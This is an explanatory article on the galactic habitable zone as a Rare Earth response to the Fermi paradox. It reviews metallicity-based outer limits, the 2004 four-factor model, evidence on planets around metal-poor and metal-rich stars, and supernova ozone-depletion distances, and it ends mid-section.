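# The galactic habitable zone as a Rare Earth answer to the Fermi paradox

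## The Fermi paradox, Rare Earth and the idea of a habitable ring

The galactic habitable zone is the part of a galaxy most likely to have planets that can support complex life for billions of years. In *The Galactic Habitable Zone I. Galactic Chemical Evolution* (2001), Gonzalez, Brownlee and Ward proposed that the Milky Way's habitable zone is a ring in its disk. Stars nearer the center are exposed to too many stellar explosions and other dangers, and stars farther out have too few of the heavy elements that make up rocky planets. In 2004, Charles Lineweaver, Yeshe Fenner and Brad Gibson calculated that the ring lies 7 to 9 kiloparsecs from the center (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). The Sun is in the middle of this range, at about 8 kiloparsecs.

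Guillermo Gonzalez and Donald Brownlee are astronomers, and Peter Ward is a paleontologist. Brownlee and Ward had already argued in their book *Rare Earth* that animal life is rare in the universe. The habitable ring extended that argument by specifying where in the galaxy such life might exist. It also gave them a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the question of why nobody else seems to be out there.

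### The Fermi paradox as an argument

The Fermi paradox is that the Galaxy's age and number of stars suggest other civilizations should have appeared and spread, yet there is no sign of them. In the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos where everybody was. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, traces the idea back to a French bestseller of 1686, in which a marchioness objects that if the Moon had inhabitants, they would already have come to us. Fermi's version attracted little notice until 1975, when Michael Hart and David Viewing separately worked out the problem.

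Prantzos, an astrophysicist in Paris, sets the paradox out as four premises:

- A. Ours is not the only technological civilization in the Galaxy.
- B. Ours is typical. It is not the first, nor the most advanced, nor the only one that wants to explore.
- C. Interstellar travel is not too difficult for civilizations slightly ahead of ours, and some of them have begun to colonize the Galaxy.
- D. Colonizing the Galaxy takes less than a few hundred million years, a small fraction of its age.

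If all four hold, the others should be here. They are not, so at least one premise is false.

Premise D surprises most people. In Prantzos's model, a civilization settles nearby habitable planets, and each colony pauses before launching its own ships. If the frontier advances at a tenth of the speed of light, one civilization and its offshoots fill the Galaxy in about 400,000 years; at a thousandth, they take about 40 million. Estimates usually range from 1 million to 100 million years, according to *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), while the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. These figures are uncertain. Prantzos notes that a few models give far longer times, and that a 2012 analysis by Keith Wiley found none of the models' assumptions strong enough to make their conclusions robust.

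People who believe in extraterrestrial civilizations usually reject C or D, arguing that the others may have no interest in travel or may not have had time to get here. Hart considered both of these answers, and also the idea that visitors have come without our noticing. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), he rejected all three and concluded that the Milky Way contains no other intelligent spacefaring species. An answer based on motive has to apply to every civilization. Prantzos grants that three or four civilizations might all stay at home, but he finds this hardly plausible for a large number of independent ones, and sets the threshold, somewhat arbitrarily by his own account, at a hundred.

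Proponents of a Rare Earth answer instead reject premise A, arguing that there are few or no other civilizations because complex life seldom arises. They need not dispute the speed of colonization or offer a theory of alien psychology. But their answer conflicts with premise B, since it means Earth is not a typical place. Many astronomers are reluctant to give up the Copernican principle, the working assumption that nothing about our position is special.

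The Rare Earth answer requires civilizations to be very rare, because one expanding civilization is enough to fill the Galaxy. Prantzos's upper limit for the number of stars with suitable planets is about a billion, so other conditions must rule out almost all of them. The question for the galactic habitable zone is how many of these stars can be ruled out by their location.

### Ward and Brownlee's book

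In *Rare Earth*, Ward and Brownlee (2000) proposed that microbes may be common in the universe while complex life is not. Ward recalls in Astronomy's *Rare Earth hypothesis* (2022) that the project grew out of a conversation about how ridiculous it was to have so many aliens in the *Star Wars* bar scene.

They argue that microbes can live in some of the harshest environments on Earth, while animals need oxygen, liquid water, moderate temperatures and conditions that stay steady for as long as they take to evolve. On Earth, that took most of the planet's history. Brownlee said in a release carried by SpaceNews that for 90 percent of that history, life was "slime at the bottom of the ocean". He later told Astronomy that the air suits both plants and animals for perhaps 10 or 20 percent of the planet's total lifetime, so a visitor landing at a random date would probably see no life.

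The book lists many conditions. The star must live for billions of years without giving off too much ultraviolet light. The planet must orbit where water stays liquid, and must have enough mass to hold an atmosphere and an ocean. It needs plate tectonics, which stabilize the climate by recycling carbon, and a magnetic field to shield it from solar radiation. A large moon should stabilize its tilt, and a giant planet like Jupiter should deflect comets. The system must also lie in a favorable part of the right kind of galaxy.

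No single condition on such a list has to be very improbable for the combination to be rare. If ten independent conditions each held on one planet in ten, only one planet in ten billion would meet them all. But the conditions are not all independent (plate tectonics probably needs water to get started, for instance), and nobody knows which are necessary, because Earth is the only known example.

Later evidence has supported some items on the list more than others. Ramirez (2020) reviewed each item in *A 20th Anniversary Review of Ward and Brownlee’s ‘Rare Earth’*. Ward and Brownlee had argued that only 5 to 6 percent of stars have planets, but astronomers now think nearly all do. It is unclear whether a Jupiter protects neighboring planets or sends comets toward them. The argument about the Moon has held up better, since without it Earth's tilt could still swing by some 50 degrees. Ramirez,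 a planetary scientist, thinks complex life might well be rare, but that the uncertainty is large enough to doubt it. His doctoral adviser, James Kasting, reviewed much the same evidence soon after the book appeared and thought it could equally support the view that complex life is common.

Unlike the moon and the magnetic field, galactic location applies to whole populations of stars at once. Nave's *Dead Zones for Life in the Universe* reproduces Ward and Brownlee's list of regions they considered unsuitable for life, including the centers of galaxies, where there is too much ionizing radiation, and their edges, where stars have too few heavy elements. Astronomers in 2001 could not look for plate tectonics on a planet of another star, but they could measure the composition of stars across the Galaxy and had at least a rough idea of where stars explode.

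### Where the heavy elements are

Astronomers use the word "metal" for every element heavier than helium, including carbon and oxygen. A star's metallicity is the proportion of these elements in it. Iron is easy to detect in starlight, so astronomers usually use it as a proxy for the rest. The standard measure, [Fe/H], is the logarithm of a star's iron-to-hydrogen ratio relative to the Sun's. A star at 0 has the same ratio as the Sun, one at −0.3 has half the Sun's ratio, and one at +0.5 has about three times as much.

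The big bang produced almost only hydrogen and helium. In *Refuges for Life in a Hostile Universe*, a magazine article for general readers, Gonzalez, Brownlee and Ward (2001) explain how stars supplied the heavier elements, which astronomers call metals. Massive stars have short lives and explode when their cores collapse, scattering oxygen, silicon and magnesium. White dwarfs, the burnt-out remains of lighter stars, explode later and supply most of the iron. New stars then form from the enriched gas. In the Sun's neighborhood, this process has raised the share of metals from almost nothing to about 2 percent of the gas by mass. Earth consists mostly of iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, so a cloud that formed before many stars had exploded could not have made a planet like it.

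The enrichment was faster in some places than in others. Astronomers divide the Milky Way's stars into four populations, which overlap in space but differ in age, motion and metallicity. The values here are the ones Gonzalez and colleagues used in 2001.

| Population | Where its stars lie | [Fe/H] | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin disk | Within about 600 light years of the Galaxy's midplane | Near 0 for young stars close to the Sun, lower farther out | Still forming stars; includes the Sun |
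| Thick disk | Within about 2,000 light years of the midplane | Average −0.6, a quarter of solar | Much older than the thin disk |
| Bulge | Around the galactic center | −1.6 to +0.55, with a peak near −0.2 | Rapid early star formation, slower since |
| Halo | A sphere reaching about 330,000 light years out | −4 to just below 0, with a peak near −1.5 | Oldest; includes about 150 globular clusters, which are dense balls of old stars |

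The halo and most of the thick disk are too poor in metals to have made many planets as large as Earth. The bulge has enough metals, but in a different mix from the Sun's, and its radiation levels are higher, which leaves the thin disk as the candidate for a habitable zone.

In the thin disk, there is proportionately less gas farther from the center, so fewer stars have formed and exploded, and metallicity drops by roughly a sixth with each kiloparsec. Stars are closer together toward the center, so a supernova is more likely to occur near any given planet, and a passing star is more likely to dislodge the comets at the edge of a planetary system.

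The explosions that supply the material for planets also threaten whatever lives on them. The habitable ring therefore depends on a middle distance where enough stars have exploded in the past and not too many explode now. In 2001 it was far from obvious how sharply defined that distance was. Gonzalez and colleagues cited observations that put the peak of supernova activity at about 60 percent of the Sun's distance from the center, where explosions are about 1.6 times as frequent as here. The importance of this modest difference depends on how close a supernova must be to do lasting harm.

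### What the zone is, and who came before

Gonzalez and colleagues modeled the galactic habitable zone on the circumstellar habitable zone, which astronomers had discussed for four decades. This is the range of distances from a star at which an Earth-like planet can keep liquid water on its surface. Closer in, the planet loses its oceans to space, and farther out they freeze. The galactic habitable zone is the region of the Milky Way where such a planet can keep its water and also provide a long-term habitat for animal-like life.

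The galactic habitable zone has an inner and an outer limit. Inside the inner limit, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, dislodged comets and the unstable planetary orbits that may come with very high metallicity make life too precarious. Beyond the outer limit, the gas contains too few heavy elements to build an Earth-sized planet.

The analogy with the habitable zone around a star is loose. A star's zone depends mainly on one quantity, the light that reaches the planet, while the Galaxy's depends on several processes, none of which sets a sharp boundary. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledged this and described the boundaries as "probabilistically defined". Planets inside the zone are much more likely to have animals, but some may be barren, and some planets outside it may have animals. Finding one inhabited planet in the outer disk would therefore not refute the idea. The ring also moves slowly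 outward over billions of years as heavy elements build up.

The 2001 paper counts a planet as habitable only if it has an ocean with some dry land, a fairly high level of oxygen, and a climate that stays stable for a very long time. Animals that breathe oxygen need these conditions, but microbes could endure a much wider range of environments, so the zone's limits do not apply to them. The authors used Earth as their standard because it is the only known example and because they suspected it was close to the best case for complex life. They assumed that a planet is less habitable the more it differs from Earth, and acknowledged that this had yet to be tested.

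In NASA's *Galactic Habitable Zones* (2001), Gonzalez says that the hypothesis "deals exclusively with complex life", which is more vulnerable to disturbances than simple life. He goes further than the hypothesis in believing that simple life is also very rare, and that complex life is probably unique in the observable universe. Ward and Brownlee, by contrast, expected microbes to be widespread.

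The 2001 paper credits several people who had already considered habitability on this scale. J. N. Clarke suggested in 1981 that a violent outburst from a galaxy's nucleus, like those astronomers see in Seyfert galaxies, could limit life across the whole galaxy. L. S. Marochnik in 1984 and B. S. Balazs in 1988 pointed to the Sun's orbit, which lies near the corotation circle, where stars go around the center in step with the spiral arms. A star there seldom crosses the arms, which are full of massive stars and giant gas clouds. Virginia Trimble asked in 1997 how the slow buildup of heavy elements limits when and where habitable planets can form. Each of them dealt with one constraint. W. C. Tucker had tried a broader treatment in 1981, but Gonzalez and colleagues considered it very superficial and seriously out of date. They brought the constraints together under one concept, although the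 2001 paper worked out only the chemical part and left radiation and comets for later.

Part of their motive was that the Sun looked odd. Gonzalez had argued in 1999 that it is rich in metals for its age and moves unusually slowly relative to its neighbors. He appealed to the weak anthropic principle, which holds that observers can only find themselves in places where observers can exist. An unusual feature of our surroundings may then be a clue to what life like ours needs, or it may be a coincidence, and the principle gives no way to tell which. The Sun's metallicity is above average but hardly anomalous. Ramirez points out that about 10 percent of the stars in Gonzalez's own comparison had a higher iron ratio.

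In their magazine article, Gonzalez and colleagues offered the zone as "at least a partial solution" to the Fermi paradox, because complex life may be so rare and isolated that we are effectively alone. Ramirez replies that even a special region contains plenty of stars, and he counts many millions within a few hundred light years of the Sun. Gonzalez and colleagues also saw that the zone makes some rival answers harder to defend. Explorers looking for a new home would keep to the ring instead of wandering the whole Galaxy, and they would have good reason to want our solar system. If the ring contains even one other civilization that travels, its absence from here is therefore harder to explain than it would be without the zone.

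## How the ring was calculated from heavy elements, time and supernovae

### The outer limit in 2001

Gonzalez and colleagues based the outer limit of the galactic habitable zone on the mass of rocky planets. They estimated a star's metallicity from its age and position, converted the metallicity into the mass of a typical planet, and asked whether such a planet could support complex life.

For the metallicity, they used a formula that Gonzalez had fitted to nearby Sun-like stars in 1999:

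[Fe/H] = −0.01 − 0.07(R − 8.5) − 0.035τ

In the formula for a star's metallicity, [Fe/H], R is the star's distance from the galactic center in kiloparsecs, and τ is its age in billions of years. [Fe/H] falls by 0.07 with each kiloparsec outward and by 0.035 with each billion years of age. The formula places the Sun at 8.5 kiloparsecs, where a newborn star has almost exactly the Sun's metallicity. It applies only to the thin disk, and it does not hold near the center or in the Galaxy's first 3 billion years.

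The next step was to get from metallicity to planet mass. Rocky planets grow from solid material in the disk of gas and dust around a young star. If the disk has twice as much solid material, a planet ends up with more than twice the mass, because it also gathers material from a wider band. Following equations by the planetary scientist Jack Lissauer, Gonzalez and colleagues assumed that mass rises as the 1.5th power of the density of solids, and that this density is proportional to metallicity. This gives:

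planet mass = 10^(1.5[Fe/H]) Earth masses

An average thick-disk star, with a metallicity of −0.6, would have planets with only about 13 percent of Earth's mass. The paper described the rule as a simplification that simulations would have to test.

They took their minimum mass from a 1998 book by John Lewis, who put the habitable range at one third to three times Earth's mass. Only the lower figure limits the zone, since a cloud with enough heavy elements to make giant Earths will probably make smaller planets too. Lewis estimated that a planet with a tenth of Earth's mass would lose its atmosphere much faster than Earth would, partly because impacts would blast gas into space. Its ocean would be a fifth as deep as Earth's, and its rigid outer shell more than twice as thick.

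A small planet may also lack plate tectonics, as Mars does. On Earth, sinking plates carry carbonate rock into the interior, where heat breaks it down, and volcanoes return the carbon dioxide to the air. Weathering of rock removes carbon dioxide faster in a warm climate. If the planet cools, removal slows while the volcanoes continue, so carbon dioxide builds up and warms the planet again. Gonzalez and colleagues thought a planet was unlikely to stay suitable for animals for long without this cycle.

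Plate tectonics also needs a lasting source of heat, which on Earth comes mainly from radioactive uranium, thorium and potassium. These are becoming scarcer relative to iron as the Galaxy ages. If Earth is typical, an Earth-mass planet forming today will have about 60 percent of Earth's present radioactive heating when it reaches Earth's age. The authors expected this decline to eventually prevent new planets from being habitable, but they did not use it to set the outer limit.

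One third of Earth's mass corresponds to an [Fe/H] of log(1/3)/1.5, or about −0.32, roughly half the Sun's metallicity. The formula gives this value at 12.9 kiloparsecs from the center for stars born now and at 10.7 kiloparsecs for stars as old as the Sun. The limit moves outward by half a kiloparsec every billion years.

These distances are sensitive to the assumptions. Gonzalez and colleagues suspected that Lewis's range was too generous. If the minimum were half Earth's mass, the limit would be 11.2 kiloparsecs for newborn stars and 9.0 for stars of the Sun's age. The metallicity gradient matters even more. *On the "Galactic Habitable Zone"* (Prantzos 2006) cites oxygen measurements that gave only half the usual gradient. Halving the gradient in the formula would put the limit for newborn stars at 17.3 kiloparsecs, about twice the Sun's distance from the center.

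Stars of the same age and distance from the galactic center also differ in metallicity. Gonzalez and colleagues assumed a spread of 0.08 in [Fe/H], equivalent to moving a star about one kiloparsec inward or outward. A widely cited 1993 survey had found a spread of 0.25, or more than three kiloparsecs. They had reasons to prefer the smaller figure, but acknowledged that a large spread would mostly obscure the effect of distance.

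### The four factors of 2004

Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson (2004), in *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life*, added an inner limit by combining the buildup of metals with the danger from supernovae and the time complex life needs to evolve. They simulated a galaxy that grows as gas falls into it, forming mainly the halo at first and then, more slowly, the disk. They adjusted the model to match the Sun's composition and the observed distribution of stars, gas and metals in the Milky Way.

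For each distance from the center, r, and each time of star formation, t, they then multiplied four factors:

P_GHZ(r, t) = SFR × P_metals × P_evol × P_SN

SFR, the star formation rate, is included because a region that forms more stars has more potential homes for life. The product is therefore a relative count of suitable planetary systems, not the chance that any one star has such a system. A region with many stars can have a high count even if only a small share of them are suitable.

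P_evol is the probability that complex life has had enough time to evolve. This took about 4 billion years on Earth, and the paper assumes that Earth is typical. It models P_evol as a cumulative normal distribution with a mean of 4 billion years and a standard deviation of 1 billion, which gives a probability of about 16 percent for a star 3 billion years old, 50 percent at 4 billion and 84 percent at 5 billion. The paper calls the assumption about Earth's timescale "highly speculative", since it comes from a single planet.

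P_SN is the probability that complex life survives nearby supernovae. It depends on the supernova rate at the star's distance from the galactic center, added up over the 4 billion years after the star formed and compared with Earth's total. P_SN is about 1 for half of Earth's exposure, 0.5 for twice and about 0 for four times. In the inner disk, exposure was once 20 times Earth's. The paper calls this scale for P_SN "somewhat arbitrary", and Prantzos objected that it makes life too fragile.

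P_metals is the relative probability that a star has an Earth-like planet, given its metallicity. It comes from Lineweaver (2001), in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*. He reasoned that stars with too few metals cannot form Earths, while stars with too many tend to have hot Jupiters, giant planets very close to their stars. These planets probably formed farther out, and on their way inward they could have destroyed any Earths or prevented them from forming. Lineweaver expressed this as:

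P(having Earths) = P(forming Earths) × [1 − P(hot Jupiter)]

He assumed that the probability of forming Earths is zero at a tenth of the Sun's metallicity and rises linearly above that. His main evidence was George Wetherill's simulations, in which extra solid material made the planets more massive but not more numerous, so more of them reached Earth's size. Under this rule, a star with half the Sun's metals is still a little under half as likely to form an Earth as a star like the Sun. The 2004 model replaced the 2001 minimum metallicity with a gradual decline in probability.

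To estimate how often stars have hot Jupiters, Lineweaver compared the metallicities of 32 stars known to have giant planets with those of Sun-like stars in general. He counted any giant orbiting within about three times Earth's distance from the Sun, a much broader definition than usual. Dividing the first distribution by the second gave a probability of hosting such a planet of about 5 percent at solar metallicity, rising to more than 95 percent above +0.4. The resulting chance of having an Earth peaks at +0.135 and drops sharply above about +0.3. He applied this curve to the history of star formation in the universe and found that the average Earth-like planet is 1.8 billion years older than ours, give or take 0.9 billion.

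Lineweaver and colleagues used all four factors to calculate a ring 7 to 9 kiloparsecs from the galactic center. It appeared about 8 billion years ago, once enough metals had built up and the supernova rate had fallen, and it has widened since. It stays centered on about 8 kiloparsecs, whereas the 2001 zone moves outward. About 75 percent of the ring's stars are older than the Sun, and the average age of its stars is about 1 billion years greater than the Sun's.

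The zone is a contour drawn around 68 percent of the suitable systems, and it contains less than about 10 percent of all the stars ever formed in the Milky Way. The contour is limited by formation time as well as location. It encloses stars that formed between 8 and 4 billion years ago and leaves out young stars in the ring, so the share of stars it contains is not the share in a favorable place. The other 32 percent of the suitable systems lie outside the contour.

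The age result also depends heavily on P_evol, which removes most young stars. If the calculation drops this factor to include life of any kind, only about 30 percent of the suitable stars are older than the Sun, and the average is about 1 billion years younger.

The Sun's place inside the zone is not very surprising, because Lineweaver and colleagues used Earth's supernova exposure and biological history to define what counts as suitable. They acknowledged this, but argued that the metallicities of stars with planets, the supernova rate and the chemical history of the Galaxy were independent evidence, and that their method did not force the Sun into the middle.

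### Do metal-rich stars lose their Earths?

When Lineweaver drew his curve, astronomers knew of only a few dozen planets, nearly all of them giants. In 2005, Debra Fischer and Jeff Valenti used a larger survey to fit a formula for the share of stars with giant planets, 0.03(Z/Z☉)², where Z/Z☉ is the star's metallicity as a multiple of the Sun's. Prantzos found that this formula gives lower probabilities than Lineweaver's curve and rises much less steeply.

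| Star's metallicity | Hot Jupiters, Lineweaver | Hot Jupiters, Fischer and Valenti's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Solar (0) | About 5% | 3% |
| 1.6 times solar (+0.2) | About 20% | 8% |
| Twice solar (+0.3) | 50% | 12% |
| Above 2.5 times solar (+0.4) | Over 95% | Over 19% |

At twice the Sun's metallicity, Lineweaver's curve removes half of the Earths and the newer formula removes about an eighth. Even an eighth may be too many, since Prantzos cites simulations by Sean Raymond and colleagues in which about a third of systems with giant planets could still form a planet of at least 0.3 Earth masses in the star's habitable zone.

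High metallicity may still reduce the number of small planets in other ways. In a 2025 simulation of planet formation, *The New Generation Planetary Population Synthesis (NGPPS) VIII*, small planets become less common above a metallicity of about +0.1. Metal-rich stars have more giant and Neptune-sized planets, whose gravity makes smaller planets collide or throws them out of the system. *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* (2024) also still reduces its planet estimate to account for hot Jupiters, although its planet frequencies have been checked against observations only fairly close to solar metallicity. The near-total loss of Earths in the 2004 model is implausible, though small planets could plausibly be moderately less common around metal-rich stars.

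### Is there a minimum metallicity?

Prantzos also replaced Lineweaver's straight line for the probability of forming Earths. He gave every star above a tenth of the Sun's metallicity the same probability, 0.4, chosen so that the overall total matched Lineweaver's. He based this on then-unpublished simulations from Bern, in which metal-poor disks formed fewer giant planets and so had material left over for Earth-sized ones. Those simulations went down only to about 0.6 of the Sun's metallicity, so he extrapolated below that. The constant probability helped to spread his habitable zone over nearly the whole galactic disk.

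Observations soon seemed to support him. NASA's Kepler space telescope searched for planets by looking for the slight dimming of a star as a planet crosses in front of it. In 2012, Lars Buchhave and colleagues found that Kepler's small planets orbit stars with a wide range of metallicities. Gowanlock and Morrison (2018), in *The Habitability of our Evolving Galaxy*, took this to mean that Earth-sized planets are common in the Galaxy, and noted that most models after 2004 assume only a weak dependence on metallicity.

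However, Kepler had observed few stars poor enough in metals to reveal a minimum. *The California-Kepler Survey. IV. Metal-rich Stars Host a Greater Diversity of Planets* (2017) acknowledged that its sample was insensitive to planets at low metallicities. In *Dependence of Small Planet Frequency on Stellar Metallicity Hidden by Their Prevalence* (2016), Zhu, Wang and Huang pointed out a statistical problem. If nearly every star above some metallicity has a small planet, more metals cannot raise the share of stars with one further. Since Kepler also missed most planets, a real dependence on metallicity could go undetected. They recommended studying stars with fewer metals than the Sun.

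Kutra, Wu and Qian (2020), in *Super-Earths and sub-Neptunes are Insensitive to Stellar Metallicity*, proposed a physical explanation for why small planets depend only weakly on their star's metallicity. The disks around young stars differ in mass much more than the stars differ in metallicity, so a massive disk can make up for a shortage of metals. Giant planets depend much more on metallicity because they need about five times as much solid material as Kepler's small planets. But the model also predicted that small planets would be rare around stars with less than half the Sun's metals.

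Boley, Christiansen and colleagues (2024), in *The First Evidence of a Host Star Metallicity Cut-off*, tested this range with TESS, a NASA satellite that uses the same method as Kepler but covers nearly the whole sky. They searched about 85,000 stars with [Fe/H] of −0.5 or lower for super-Earths, planets somewhat larger than Earth. Extending the trend from Kepler's stars, they expected about 5.7 percent of these stars to have one in a close orbit. Most such planets never cross in front of their star as seen from Earth, or are too small to detect, so the search would catch only about 1.4 percent of them. The team therefore expected to find about 68 planets, but found none.

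The result implies that at most 1.67 percent of stars with metallicities between −0.75 and −0.5 have super-Earths, whereas extending the trend gives about 6 percent. The team checked its method on 23,000 stars with higher metallicities, between −0.5 and −0.25, and found three candidates, consistent with the rate from Kepler.

Boley and colleagues fitted a curve to the combined data and placed the start of the cut-off at −0.31 ± 0.02. This is close to the 2001 minimum of −0.32, but it marks part of a steep decline, not a point where planets disappear. On their curve, super-Earths are about half as common at −0.31 as at solar metallicity, and about a ninth as common at −0.5. The magazine Eos reported the requirement as at least 32 percent of the Sun's metals, which corresponds to −0.5. With that value, the 2001 formula gives an outer limit of about 15.5 kiloparsecs for stars born now and 13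 for stars as old as the Sun.

The TESS result restores a lower limit for one class of planet, but the search covered only orbits of 1 to 10 days, where planets around a Sun-like star are far too hot for life. Boley and colleagues suspect that metal-poor stars also have fewer planets in wider orbits, because their disks have less mass and disperse sooner, but testing this will take longer observations. It is also possible that planets below the cut-off still form but cannot grow beyond Earth's mass. In that case, planets with a third to all of Earth's mass, which Gonzalez and colleagues counted as habitable, could still be common there.

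Some metal-poor stars do have planets. *A four-planet system orbiting the old thick disk star TOI-1203* (2025) describes a star about 12.5 billion years old with an [Fe/H] of −0.39, slightly below the 2001 minimum. Under the 2001 mass rule, its rocky planets would have about a quarter of Earth's mass, yet one of its planets has at least five times Earth's mass. This may be partly because iron is a poor guide to the composition of such stars. TOI-1203's ratio of elements such as magnesium and silicon to iron is about 1.6 times the Sun's, and these elements are also ingredients of rock. A limit based on iron alone could therefore exclude too many thick disk stars.

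One system is little evidence of how common such planets are. *An Ultra-Short Period Super-Earth and Sub-Neptune Spanning the Radius Valley* (2025), a study of another thick-disk star, describes it as unclear whether the shortage of known planets around stars of this kind is real or due to limited observations. Metals are scarcer still in the halo, where Bashi, Kunimoto and colleagues (2026) searched 11,190 stars and confirmed no planets (*Exoplanets in ancient stellar populations*). Hot Jupiters are clearly rarer there than in the disk. But for planets between two and eight times Earth's radius, the team would have expected only about three detections even if these planets were as common in the halo as around Kepler's stars, so finding none is weak evidence that they are rarer there.

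Models disagree about the minimum metallicity. Those listed by Boley and colleagues put it anywhere from about −2.5 to above the Sun's metallicity, depending on how dust grains collect and how turbulent the disk is. In the simulations of *Dependence of Planet populations on Stellar Mass and Metallicity* (2025), super-Earths are about equally common from −0.2 to +0.4 and become harder to form around very metal-poor stars. Metallicity may matter more for red dwarfs, which are smaller and cooler than the Sun. *An Increase in Small-planet Occurrence with Metallicity for Late-type Dwarf Stars* (2020) found that planets of two to five Earth radii become more common around them in direct proportion to the star's metal content. In July 2026, *Uniform Metallicity Measurements of M Dwarf Planet Hosts Support Metallicity-Dependent Sub-Neptune Formation* still described the general relationship for small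 planets as not conclusively settled.

Calculating the galactic habitable zone requires knowing what share of stars at each metallicity have an Earth-sized planet at a temperate distance. Nobody has measured this. According to *Are We There Yet?* (2025), most estimates of how common such planets are do not account for the star's composition.

Current evidence suggests that planet formation becomes difficult somewhere between half and a third of the Sun's metallicity. This could plausibly set an outer limit, but under the 2001 formula that limit would lie well beyond 9 kiloparsecs for most stars. High metallicity also gives little reason to exclude the inner disk, because hot Jupiters now appear to destroy far fewer Earths than Lineweaver assumed. The case for an inner edge at 7 kiloparsecs therefore depends mainly on supernovae.

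## What later models found about supernovae and habitable planets

### How close is too close?

A nearby supernova would harm life on land mainly by thinning the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Gamma rays and cosmic rays (fast charged particles, mostly protons) from the explosion break up nitrogen molecules in the air, and the freed nitrogen forms nitric oxide. A nitric oxide molecule takes an oxygen atom from ozone, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. It can repeat this cycle several hundred times before another reaction stops it.

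Gehrels, Laird and colleagues (2003), in *Ozone Depletion from Nearby Supernovae*, simulated this chemistry with a NASA atmospheric model. They set the threshold for serious biological harm at a doubling of the damaging ultraviolet light at the ground, which requires a loss of about 47 percent of the ozone. A massive star would have to explode within about 8 parsecs (26 light years) of Earth to destroy that much ozone, and they estimated that this happens about 1.5 times per billion years. Since animals have existed for only about half a billion years, they concluded that supernovae may be a less important cause of mass extinctions than scientists had thought.

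Prantzos repeated the estimate with a more realistic distribution of massive stars and got about one such supernova per billion years. He used this figure to criticize the 2004 model's cutoff at four times the local rate, which would still leave 250 million years between dangerous explosions. Much of the life in the sea would survive because a couple of meters of water block ultraviolet light, and on Earth sea life needed only a few hundred million years to spread onto land and produce dinosaurs and humans. Prantzos thought that only a much higher frequency, such as more than one explosion every few tens of millions of years, might keep complex life off the land permanently.

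His argument depends on the danger distance, because the number of supernovae within a given distance rises roughly with its cube. In *Terrestrial Effects of Nearby Supernovae*, Thomas and Yelland (2023) assumed that supernovae put more energy into cosmic rays than Gehrels and colleagues had. They calculated an average ozone loss of 62 percent for a supernova at 20 parsecs, 17 percent at 50 and 2 percent at 100, and argued for a danger distance of at least 20 parsecs. At 20 parsecs, dangerous supernovae would be about 16 times as frequent. Where the supernova rate is four times the local one, Prantzos's interval of 250 million years between dangerous supernovae would shrink to 16 million, short enough to meet his condition for keeping the land empty.

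But supernovae near the Sun may also be rarer than he assumed. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025) used a count of 24,706 hot, bright stars to estimate that only 2 to 2.5 massive stars explode within 20 parsecs of the Sun per billion years. At four times that rate, explosions would be 100 to 125 million years apart. Prantzos's objection therefore still holds if both newer figures are right, though life would have less time to recover.

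Calculations of ozone loss from a nearby supernova disagree. Gehrels and colleagues modeled a supernova at 10 parsecs by raising cosmic rays to 100 times their present level, and found that the cosmic rays alone destroyed 22 percent of the ozone. Christoudias, Kirkby and colleagues, in *Earth's atmosphere protects the biosphere from nearby supernovae*, used the same increase in a more complete model of the atmosphere and climate, and found a loss of about 10 percent, mostly near the poles. The loss was smaller because some of the reactions that cosmic rays set off produce ozone or slow its destruction. The study did not assess the direct effect of the radiation on animals.

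Exploding white dwarfs add to the uncertainty. *Are Local Group Dwarf Spheroidal Galaxies the First Safe Planet-hosting Environments?* (2025) uses a danger distance of 14 parsecs for exploding massive stars but about 100 parsecs for exploding white dwarfs.

Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, chose a far smaller distance, 0.3 parsecs, because they asked what would kill all life on a planet, including microbes. They pointed out that an extinction about 445 million years ago removed 85 percent of marine species but delayed life on Earth by only about 10 million years. They therefore set the threshold for killing all life at about a million times the energy per unit area that a gamma-ray burst would need to deliver to destroy much of the ozone layer. For comparison, a supernova would have to be within 0.04 parsecs to boil Earth's oceans.

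A sphere with a radius of 8 parsecs has about 19,000 times the volume of one with a radius of 0.3 parsecs. The larger sphere marks severe ozone loss and the smaller one total extinction, so they are not competing estimates of the same danger. The galactic habitable zone is about animals, which makes the larger distance more relevant. But ozone loss would rule out a region only if it recurred often enough to prevent recovery, and nobody knows how long recovery takes on other planets.

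### Chance per star and number of planets

Models of the zone also differ in whether they measure the chance that a given star has a habitable planet or the number of such planets in a given area of the disk. One of these can be highest in the inner Galaxy while the other is highest in the outer Galaxy.

*A Model of Habitability Within the Milky Way Galaxy* (Gowanlock, Patton and McConnell, 2011) used a scale length of 2.6 kiloparsecs for the thin disk, taken from a survey of star counts. Over that distance, the density of stars falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Between 2.5 and 8 kiloparsecs from the center, it falls by a factor of e^(5.5/2.6), or about 8. Even if a star at 2.5 kiloparsecs were only a quarter as likely to have a habitable planet as one at 8, an equal area of disk there would still contain about twice as many habitable planets.

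Counting the planets in a whole ring gives yet another answer. A ring at 2.5 kiloparsecs has less than a third the area of an equally wide ring at 8, so in this example it would contain about two thirds as many habitable planets. Gowanlock and Morrison describe the same effect in a 2013 study of the Andromeda galaxy by Leticia Carigi and colleagues. Habitable planets were most densely packed 3 to 7 kiloparsecs from Andromeda's center, but most numerous at 12 to 14.

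Prantzos found that a star's chance of having a habitable planet was highest about 10 kiloparsecs from the center of the Milky Way, but the curve was so broad that he thought the habitable zone might cover the whole disk. When he multiplied this chance by the density of stars, the density of habitable planets was highest in the inner Galaxy.

### Why the models disagree

Gowanlock and colleagues simulated a one-degree slice of the disk star by star. They chose which stars would explode and gave each explosion a danger distance based on its brightness, which was 8 parsecs for an average massive star. They then recorded when each planet was hit. Hits had no effect until a planet had an ozone layer, which they assumed took about 2.5 billion years to form. A later hit set land animals back 0.4 to 3.8 billion years, a much slower recovery than Prantzos expected.

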